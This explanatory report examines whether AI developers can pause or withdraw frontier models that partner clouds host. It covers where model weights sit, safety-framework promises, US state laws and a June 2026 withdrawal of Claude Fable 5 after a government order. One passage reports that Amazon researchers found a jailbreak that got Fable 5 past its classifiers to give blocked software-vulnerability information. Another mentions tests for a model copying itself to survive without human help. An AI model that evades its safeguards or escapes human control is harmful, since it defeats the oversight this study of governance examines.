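# Whether a developer can pause or withdraw a frontier model that partner clouds host

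## How partner clouds come to run a frontier model, and what stopping it requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that train such models, called developers here, include OpenAI and Anthropic. They sell access through their own services and also let big cloud companies, called hosts here, serve the models to the hosts' own customers. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, and Google offers them through Vertex AI, which it has renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through Foundry.

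Several developers have said they would stop deploying a model if they found it too dangerous. A developer that runs every copy of its model itself mostly has to decide to stop. If a partner cloud hosts the model, the developer may need the cloud's help, and how much depends on where the model's files are stored and whose staff run the servers.

### Weights and inference

A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that the developer's computers adjusted during training until the model gave good answers. The weights are stored in files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

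To run a model, a process called inference, a server loads the weights into the memory of its chips, takes in a customer's text and computes a reply. It doesn't have to contact the developer at any point. A company that operates the servers normally needs a working copy of the weights, and with that copy it can keep serving the model whatever the developer does. Some proposals would change this by encrypting the weights so that they run only with the developer's key. Customers get only a web address to which their programs send requests, and whoever controls that address can refuse to answer.

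### One request, four routes

If an insurance company's program asks a model to summarise a claim, the request can take one of four routes, depending on which product the insurer has bought.

| Route | Products | Who operates the servers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Anthropic's Claude API | Anthropic |
| A host's service | Claude in Amazon Bedrock; Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed); OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry | Amazon; Google; Microsoft |
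| A service that a cloud sells and the developer runs | Claude Platform on AWS; Claude in Microsoft Foundry; Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic |
| An isolated government cloud | Versions of a host's service on a closed network | Normally the host |

On the developer's own service, the request goes to an address that Anthropic controls. Anthropic checks the insurer's key, runs the model and sends back the summary. It does much of this on machines it rents from cloud companies, so the weights are stored in those companies' buildings. A cloud company could in principle cut the power or end the lease, but Anthropic's staff run the software and decide which models to serve, so they can stop one by changing their own settings. Anthropic can also see how customers use the model, except where it has agreed to keep no data.

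On Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS checks the insurer's credentials, runs Claude on its own servers and returns the summary, all within its own network. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a dedicated deployment account for each developer's models that the developer cannot enter. This is fairly good evidence that a working copy of Claude sits in an account that AWS controls and Anthropic cannot access. If Anthropic wants the model to stop answering there, either someone at AWS has to act or AWS has to have built a control that Anthropic can use from outside. AWS neither mentions such a control nor rules one out.

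Anthropic influences the terms on which AWS serves its models. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 belong to Anthropic's most capable generally available line. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want either model must first let AWS keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them, because Anthropic made human review a condition of access. If a customer's settings don't allow this, Bedrock lists the model as unavailable and rejects the request. Anthropic also decides which customers qualify for an exemption. AWS can therefore already block a particular model for a particular account, and it does so under a rule that Anthropic asked for. Blocking the model for every account at once is presumably no harder to engineer.

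AWS itself reviews the traffic to Anthropic's models on Bedrock, and it shares no prompts or replies with developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes much the same treatment for OpenAI's models, though for most of those AWS keeps only the exchanges that its automatic filters flag. AWS can suspend a customer from any model, but the developer may not learn from Bedrock that there is a reason to pause or withdraw a model.

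Google's arrangement has the same structure, but it lets Anthropic see how customers use two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the servers, sets the quotas and sends the bill. Google Cloud does not log prompts by default for most models from outside developers. The exceptions include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a sister model that Anthropic offers only to selected customers. Under the abuse-monitoring rules in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, customers of these two models must agree to share their prompts and replies with Anthropic. Google Cloud sends Anthropic the logs in real time, and customers cannot tamper with them. Anthropic could therefore see an attack on Google's servers as it happens, but as far as the published rules show, the power to suspend the attacker's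 account belongs to Google.

AWS and Google handle access to usage data for the same developer's model in opposite ways, which suggests that access depends more on negotiation than on technology. Google Cloud does not tell customers who holds the weights, though it could hardly run Claude without a working copy.

If the insurer uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its request stays with Microsoft. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, has its own employees review suspicious traffic and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. It also says the models do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. Before Claude came to Foundry, Microsoft claimed "no runtime connections to the model providers". Taken literally, this means OpenAI has no live channel for a stop command and would have to ask Microsoft to act. When Microsoft announced GPT-6 Astra on Foundry,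 it described a limited access programme and prices but did not say who could switch the model off. Microsoft also holds a licence to OpenAI's models, a contractual right to use them that can outlast any single hosting arrangement.

The clouds also sell versions of Claude that they do not run. AWS launched Claude Platform on AWS on 11 May and told customers that Anthropic operates it and processes their data outside AWS's security boundary (AWS, 2026). To use this service, the insurer signs its request with AWS credentials. An AWS gateway checks them, issues a digital identity pass and forwards the request to Anthropic, whose servers generate the summary. AWS then adds the charge to the insurer's usual bill. Either company can end access: AWS can refuse the credentials, and Anthropic can turn the model off. Anthropic handles the data under the same retention policy as on its own service.

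Anthropic operates the service but does not necessarily own the machines it runs on. AWS warned in its May guide that requests might run on Anthropic's primary cloud. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* states that Anthropic runs the model on AWS infrastructure for workspaces created since 18 September 2026. The weights may then be in an Amazon data centre, as they are under Bedrock, but with Anthropic's staff controlling the software around them. Neither company tells customers whether AWS employees could access the weights.

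Foundry has a similar split. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference for Claude there. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* shows that some of the smaller Claude models can run on Azure machines, while Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Microsoft therefore has no obvious need for a copy of Fable. The Foundry catalogue lists both GPT-6 Astra, which Microsoft would have to shut down, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic could shut down alone. Google Cloud sells both Google-managed and Anthropic-managed Claude, so knowing which cloud a customer buys from is not enough to tell who can shut a model down. Inference for the Anthropic-managed kind also runs on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

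Public documents only partly explain the fourth route, in which some government agencies use isolated clouds, data centres that a host keeps off the public internet. Requests stay inside the closed network, so the server that handles them needs its own copy of the weights there. A developer outside has no connection for monitoring usage or sending commands, so someone with permission to work inside must make any change. Anthropic directs customers who need IL4 or IL5, the US Defense Department's grades for sensitive but unclassified data, to Bedrock, which AWS operates. The two companies' customer guides do not explain who could turn off a model on a classified network, or whether the developer would ever see a log.

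### Ending access and deleting the weights

A host can end access to a model by setting its servers to reject requests for it, and can restore access by changing the settings back. Deleting the model takes more work because a host usually has many copies. Google's recommended address for Claude sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity, so the weights have to be ready in all of those regions, and there may also be backups. Customers can create further versions too. Microsoft lets them fine-tune OpenAI's models, or train them further, on their own data. It keeps each resulting version for that customer's exclusive use, and the customer can delete it at any time. Microsoft does not explain what would happen to these versions if OpenAI asked it to take down the original.

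None of the three hosts tells customers whether a developer can demand that a model be deleted, or how the developer would confirm the deletion. Confirming it is hard because no outside test can prove that a file no longer exists. Ending access should be enough to prevent misuse by customers, provided the host is honest and keeps the files safe. Deletion matters more if someone might steal the files or the host might keep using the model itself.

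A stop also has to cover every service through which customers can reach the model. Anthropic tells customers they can run work on Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS at the same time and switch between them when one fails. This helps customers avoid outages, but it also means that a stop on one service may only move the traffic to another.

### Pause, withdrawal and retirement

A pause is a temporary stop to developing, releasing or serving a model. A developer that pauses before any host has a copy of the model needs nobody's cooperation, and no customer loses anything it already had.

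A withdrawal ends customers' access to a model they are already using, in response to a danger or a legal order. It is the hardest kind of stop to carry out because it can come with little or no warning, every company that serves the model has to act at about the same time, and customers may have no replacement ready.

Retirement is more routine, since an old version ends on a schedule, with advance notice and normally a newer model to move to. Google sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it manages, and they can differ from Anthropic's. Some customers may also keep access to a retired model. Under AWS's lifecycle rules, as quoted in Schematical's *Beware of AWS Bedrock’s Legacy and End-Of-Life Models*, requests to a model fail after its end date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider for continued access. This exception requires somebody to have kept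 the weights. A smooth retirement is therefore weak evidence that a developer could manage a withdrawal.

### Ability, right and willingness

A promise to stop a model is credible only if the developer is technically able to end access (ability), is legally entitled to do so (right), and has enough reason to follow through when the time comes (willingness). A developer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

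A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, promises to withdraw its model if tests show that it helps people make biological weapons. Larkspur's contract with its host, Northgate, obliges Northgate to take down any model within a day of being asked. But only Northgate's engineers can turn off Northgate's servers, and if they delay, Larkspur can do little except sue. Larkspur's engineers could stop the model on its own service in minutes, but the company has sold a bank two years of guaranteed access with no exception for safety. Even if both contracts were perfect, Larkspur's board might not withdraw the model, because it brings in most of the company's income and a rival would gladly take the customers.

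AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that developers can attach their own licence terms to the models they sell on Bedrock. Google Cloud applies Anthropic's commercial terms to customers who use Claude there. A developer can therefore have a contract with a customer whose requests it cannot block.

Hosts also have obligations to their customers. AWS's customer agreement usually requires it to give notice before discontinuing a service, except in an emergency, when it loses licence rights to third-party intellectual property, or when the law requires it. A government order easily fits these exceptions. A developer's own concern about its model fits less clearly, unless AWS agrees that it is an emergency or the developer can revoke AWS's licence. The contract between the developer and the host would probably settle the question, but the hosts' customer documentation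 does not reproduce it.

Willingness is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. A developer can easily promise to withdraw a model later, but everybody who hears the promise knows that keeping it may cost the company a large part of its revenue. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a promise persuades others only if they can see that the promiser will have reason to keep it later, so people can gain by limiting their own future choices. One of his examples is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which makes lenders willing to trust a company with money because they can take it to court.

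Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a similar problem in government policy in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). Suppose a government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People can work out that once the houses are up, the government will prefer building levees to letting them flood, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees. The government need not have lied, because its best choice changed once the houses were there.

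A widely used model is in much the same position as the houses. If customers expect that the developer will never withdraw it, they have little reason to keep a replacement ready. A withdrawal would then hurt them more, and the developer would have more to lose by ordering it, so the customers' expectation turns out to be reasonable.

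## What developers have promised to do, and who can hold them to it

Developers have put most of their promises to stop developing or deploying a model into safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Most of the promises concern unreleased models, and few cover a model that another company is already serving.

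### The Seoul commitments

The most widely shared promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes their promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the signatories, along with the three big hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

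The clause does not mention withdrawal. It reads more naturally as covering the decision to release a model, although one could argue that a company deploys a model again each day it serves it. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The governments attached no penalty for breaking the promise.

The hosts' signatures add less than they seem to. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the companies made promises about "their frontier AI models and systems". Amazon deploys Claude in the everyday sense, but Claude is Anthropic's model, so Amazon could reasonably argue that Anthropic, not Amazon, made the promise about Claude.

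### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models needed stronger safeguards than it had in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

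Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and improvements in training methods. It aimed to set its warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin before the model became dangerous.

Anthropic promised much less about models that customers already had. If it found that it had underestimated a model's capabilities, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic expected that the safety margin would mean it rarely had to withdraw a model. It also promised that partners would keep the models they already had during a pause in training, so a pause posed little risk to hosts.

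The 2023 policy required Anthropic's contracts with hosts, which it called distribution partners, to bind them to the same or similar safety measures as Anthropic's own. For models at level 3 and above, Anthropic also had to be able to restrict access in an extreme emergency, but it did not explain how it would do this on a partner's servers.

Anthropic's promise about released models was firmer by May 2025. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needed level 3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those measures were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic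 still expected such drastic steps to be rare, but it had plainly promised to take them if necessary. It also had to document how its safeguards would hold up in a partner's environment. A host could have asked what the promise of withdrawal meant for the copies on its own servers.

The promise lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version dated 8 July, contains a promise to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

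- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

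Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. A model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, but could not do the researchers' jobs, would trigger neither promise. Anthropic plans to keep safeguards against that danger at least as strong as its level 3 protections. But it has removed the clause about de-deploying a model, and a promise to delay deployment does not clearly cover a model that customers are already using.

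After readers questioned the new wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. That freedom doesn't help anyone trying to make Anthropic's leaders pause when they don't want to.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also worried that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently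 possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic added that governments had moved more slowly than it expected.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its influence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

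Critics have mostly accepted this logic but disliked its consequences. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy changes with the company's valuation, which was around $4 billion when Anthropic made the promise and $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise. The piece doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates alone couldn't show that. Its complaint is that the promise disappeared because it had become a disadvantage, and that nobody had to lie for this to happen. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, adds that the probability a prediction market gave to Anthropic ever pausing under its policy had fallen from about a third to about 2 percent.

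The same essay reports a more sympathetic reading from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. According to the essay, GovAI's analysis of the new policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, agreed that the competition problem is real, noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and preferred an honest limit to a promise nobody would keep. It also warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now copy the retreat.

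I think both sides' points can be true at once, and the episode looks a lot like Kydland and Prescott's flood plain.

A company has more to lose from a pause as it grows, so keeping a promise it made sincerely in 2023 could stop being its best choice by 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, but it gave up the promise anyway. Changing the policy requires the board's approval after consulting a trust that elects some of the directors, but this procedure did not prevent the change.

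### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses on the decision to release a model. When a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, Google may deploy it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not say who performs that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

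Google DeepMind also monitors models after release and may revise its risk assessment when it learns of an incident. Its framework doesn't commit it to withdrawing a model if the revised assessment is bad. When judging a misuse risk, Google may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add less danger. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one release, but it makes stopping harder to justify as more companies reach the same level of capability.

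xAI, which develops the Grok models, is more direct about systems that are already running. xAI (2026) undertakes to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If leaving a system on would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The word "may" leaves xAI free not to, and it doesn't explain how it would shut down a copy on another company's servers.

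| Promise | Does it cover released models? | Does it mention hosts? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not expressly | Three hosts signed, for "their" models | Each company |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, but it favours continued service | Yes, contracts must bind partners | Anthropic's management |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, withdrawal as a last resort | Yes, without naming any | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
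| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk reports cover them, with no promise to withdraw | The officer reviews major deployment contracts | The same two people, plus the board and trust if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Monitoring, with no promise to withdraw | No | An unnamed governance function |
| xAI, 2026 | Yes, an optional temporary shutdown | No | Nobody named |

### The hosts' own frameworks

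A host could fill this gap by promising to stop serving any model that turns out to be dangerous, whoever trained it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes Amazon's and Microsoft's safety frameworks in its list of twelve. But the companies wrote these frameworks mainly as developers.

Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework is the clearest about which models it covers. In it, Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its risk thresholds without suitable safeguards. The promise covers Amazon's own Nova models but not Claude, which Anthropic develops and Amazon hosts on Bedrock.

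Microsoft's commitments are less clear. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) imposes extra requirements on highly capable models and leaves the rest to the company's general AI rules. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. Someone could stretch "deployment" to include OpenAI's models on Foundry, but Microsoft would decide whether the risk was too great. The promise does not seem to require Microsoft to act because OpenAI or Anthropic asks.

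Google's framework covers the models that Google develops. Google compares them with other companies' models when it estimates how much risk its own would add. Google Cloud therefore has no duty under the framework to stop serving Claude, even if Anthropic decides that Claude is dangerous.

### Whether anyone could sue

A customer who wanted to enforce a developer's promise to pause would first have to show that the promise was part of their contract. That would be difficult because a safety framework is addressed to the public, the developer reserves the right to change it, and business contracts often contain a clause limiting the agreement to its written terms. A customer could try to add the promise to its own contract, but most customers want a guarantee that the model will stay available. The people a withdrawal would protect, such as the possible victims of a biological attack, usually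 have no contract with the developer.

Customers in some places may also be able to sue under consumer law. In California, a person who has lost money because of a deceptive business practice can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. In *Kwikset* (2011), the state's supreme court allowed a suit by people who had bought locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A.", on the ground that they would not have bought them otherwise. A customer who chose Claude because of the pause promise might argue something similar. But the locks were mislabelled from the start, whereas Anthropic openly changed its policy, so a customer would probably have to show that it had misled people while the promise was still in force.

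Investors can also sue over misleading statements. This may become more relevant to Anthropic, which filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Courts tend to be sceptical of such suits when the statement is a general promise of good conduct. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which the chief executive had violated, because it regarded the code as aspirational. A precise commitment to withdraw a model under stated conditions would be easier to sue over than a goal or a plan, so companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to keep their promises vague.

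### California and New York

California has some power to enforce these policies under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deploying a model and responds to serious incidents. It does not have to include a promise to withdraw a model. If a company includes one and ignores it, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

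A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore penalise a company that ignored a withdrawal clause still in its published framework, but not one that openly removed the clause, as Anthropic did with its own.

SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is complying with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, although employees who report dangers have separate protections against retaliation.

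The size of the penalty also matters. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a reported projection of $10.9 billion in quarterly revenue for Anthropic. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every twelve minutes. A court might find several violations, and bad publicity could cost far more, but the fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw its best-selling model.

Anthropic handles its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations in California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for internal practices that go beyond the law. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy might therefore not violate the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The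 attorney general could still argue that the promise misled the public.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and will bar them from making materially misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act gives private citizens no right to sue. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have come much closer to a legal duty to stop, but the governor and legislature dropped it in later amendments that moved the act closer to California's.

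Both laws put these duties on the company that trains a model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have to publish frameworks for their own large models, but hosting Claude doesn't make Amazon its developer. If Anthropic promised in its legal framework to withdraw Claude everywhere and Amazon kept serving it, California could pursue Anthropic for breaking the framework but would have no obvious claim against Amazon under SB 53. Governments have other powers to order a withdrawal that don't depend on what a developer has promised.

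### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has accepted a different kind of outside check. When it restructured as a for-profit company in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to the change, because a nonprofit controlled it and both officials supervise charities. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the foundation's safety and security committee can halt releases of new models.

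OpenAI's commitments to the two officials make this power fairly strong on paper. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the 2025 terms, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive is normally one of the two people who decide.

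The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI dismantled the committee or ignored its orders. Customers and the public would have to persuade them to act, since private citizens generally cannot enforce a charity's duties. Neither official can easily make the committee use its power. If its members think a model is safe enough, the undertakings give outsiders no way to overrule them.

The published power is also about releases, so it may not cover a model that is already in use. The committee could presumably press OpenAI to withdraw such a model from ChatGPT and its own developer service. But Microsoft is not a party to the undertakings, and it runs OpenAI's models on its own servers. An order from the committee would bind OpenAI, which would then have to rely on its contract with Microsoft, or on Microsoft's goodwill, to get the model removed from Foundry.

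## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every cloud in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every service that sold them because the US government had restricted who could use them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each lost a model they had just started selling. This is probably the clearest case so far of a frontier model being withdrawn from several partner clouds at once, although Anthropic was responding to a government order that it thought was a mistake.

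### From the launch to the warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it offered that version only to a small group in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models in cyberdefence. Everyone else was offered Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

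The hosts began selling Fable 5 the same day. AWS (2026) offered it through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced its availability on Google Cloud in *Claude Fable 5*, and Microsoft added it to Foundry. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began rolling it out in Copilot, its programming assistant.

Amazon's researchers were meanwhile testing Fable 5's safeguards, and they found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its restrictions. It led Fable 5 to give information about software weaknesses that the classifiers should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he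 did so that day.

That account relies on people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted the warning to look unplanned. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. Axios also found that at least five other companies, which it did not name, contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

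Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Anthropic left both models up, although it could have stopped Fable on its own service that afternoon.

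### The order and its reach

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The directive relied on export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology out of the country. Some lawyers doubted that those rules could apply to a model that customers only use online.

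The order let American citizens in the United States keep using Fable 5, but it covered even foreigners living there, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the government treats giving them access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic decided that the only way to comply was to disable both models for everyone.

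A host would have had at least as much trouble telling users apart by nationality. When a company's program calls a model on Bedrock, AWS checks the company's credentials, which do not normally show the nationality of the employee who typed the question.

The worldwide shutdown therefore went further than the order's wording, and the hosts cut off their American customers because Anthropic asked them to. This is some evidence that hosts will follow a developer's request, but not strong evidence, since nobody had a narrower way to comply ready that evening.

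### How long it took

At about 8:50 pm Eastern, three and a half hours after the directive, Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended both models. IsDown's copy of the notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives the time as 12:50 am on 13 June, apparently in UTC, which is four hours ahead of Eastern time in summer.

The notice came before the suspension had taken effect for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps at 9:01 pm. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes a script that repeatedly sent a greeting to the model through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' programs use. The model replied just before 9:58 pm, but the next attempt, a minute later, returned an error. Willison's access through Anthropic's own API ended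 about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive.

Amazon's notice falls between those two times. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a log from another status tracker, puts it at 01:26 UTC on 13 June (9:26 pm Eastern on 12 June), 4 hours and 5 minutes after the directive. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has the same text, in which Amazon says Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Both trackers file the notice under Amazon's Northern Virginia region, even though the request was global.

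The notice shows when Amazon announced the removal, but Bedrock may have stopped serving the models somewhat earlier or later. If Anthropic made its request only after the directive arrived, Amazon had at most about four hours before it posted the notice, and may have had only a few minutes. Amazon announced the removal 33 minutes before Anthropic's own API rejected Willison's request. Anthropic could stop that API without another company's help, yet took more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. It probably spent much of that time reading the order, arguing with officials and preparing the change, so these times are weak evidence of whether Amazon was slow.

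The public record gives no equivalent time for Google. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch on 9 June but not the suspension. The evidence that Google removed the model is indirect. Around 30 June, Google Cloud told developers on its forum that Fable 5 would be "returning soon", and on the same day Anthropic promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry. Given the penalties Anthropic faced, Google presumably removed the model on the same night as Amazon, but the public record is also consistent with removal the next day.

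Microsoft does not seem to have published a time for Foundry either. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) announced in an editor's note of 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 across all Copilot experiences "effective today", following Anthropic's announcement. If GitHub was using American time, it suspended the model before midnight that day.

Microsoft's timing matters less because Anthropic runs Fable for Foundry itself and, if it already did so in June, could end access without Microsoft's help. Copilot looks similar, because GitHub had warned customers that Anthropic would keep their Fable prompts and replies for up to 30 days, which suggests that the requests reached Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also operated Claude Platform on AWS. A host probably had to act only for Bedrock and the Google-managed service, and of those two, Bedrock alone has a public timestamp.

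Some customers reached the model through a reseller. Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites, resells access to many models through its AI Gateway. Vercel announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had cut off all users and did not know whether access would ever return. Once every supplier above a reseller has stopped serving a model, the reseller can't provide it, whether or not it cooperates.

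### Running sessions and prepaid capacity

Anthropic designed Fable 5 for long jobs, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes it as able to work on its own across tasks that last several days. An agent doing such a job sends the model a new request at each step, so a job running on the evening of 12 June would have failed at its next step after the cut-off. Willison's log shows a normal reply followed a minute later by an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The API did not switch the request to Opus automatically, so the job would have stopped unless the customer's software had a fallback.

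Willison's greetings were too short to show whether Anthropic let a half-written reply finish. Nobody seems to have published a similar log for Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry, so we don't know how those services treated requests in progress. The hosts kept every other Claude model running, so a customer could often recover by changing the model's name in a setting.

It is harder to trace what happened to prepaid capacity. Google Cloud lists Fable 5 as available with Provisioned Throughput, which lets a customer reserve a fixed amount of a model's capacity in advance. A customer who had reserved capacity for Fable 5 on 9 June would have been unable to use it by the weekend. Amazon and GitHub did not mention refunds, credits or extensions in their notices. The hosts may have settled such cases privately, and there may not have been many, since the model was only three days old.

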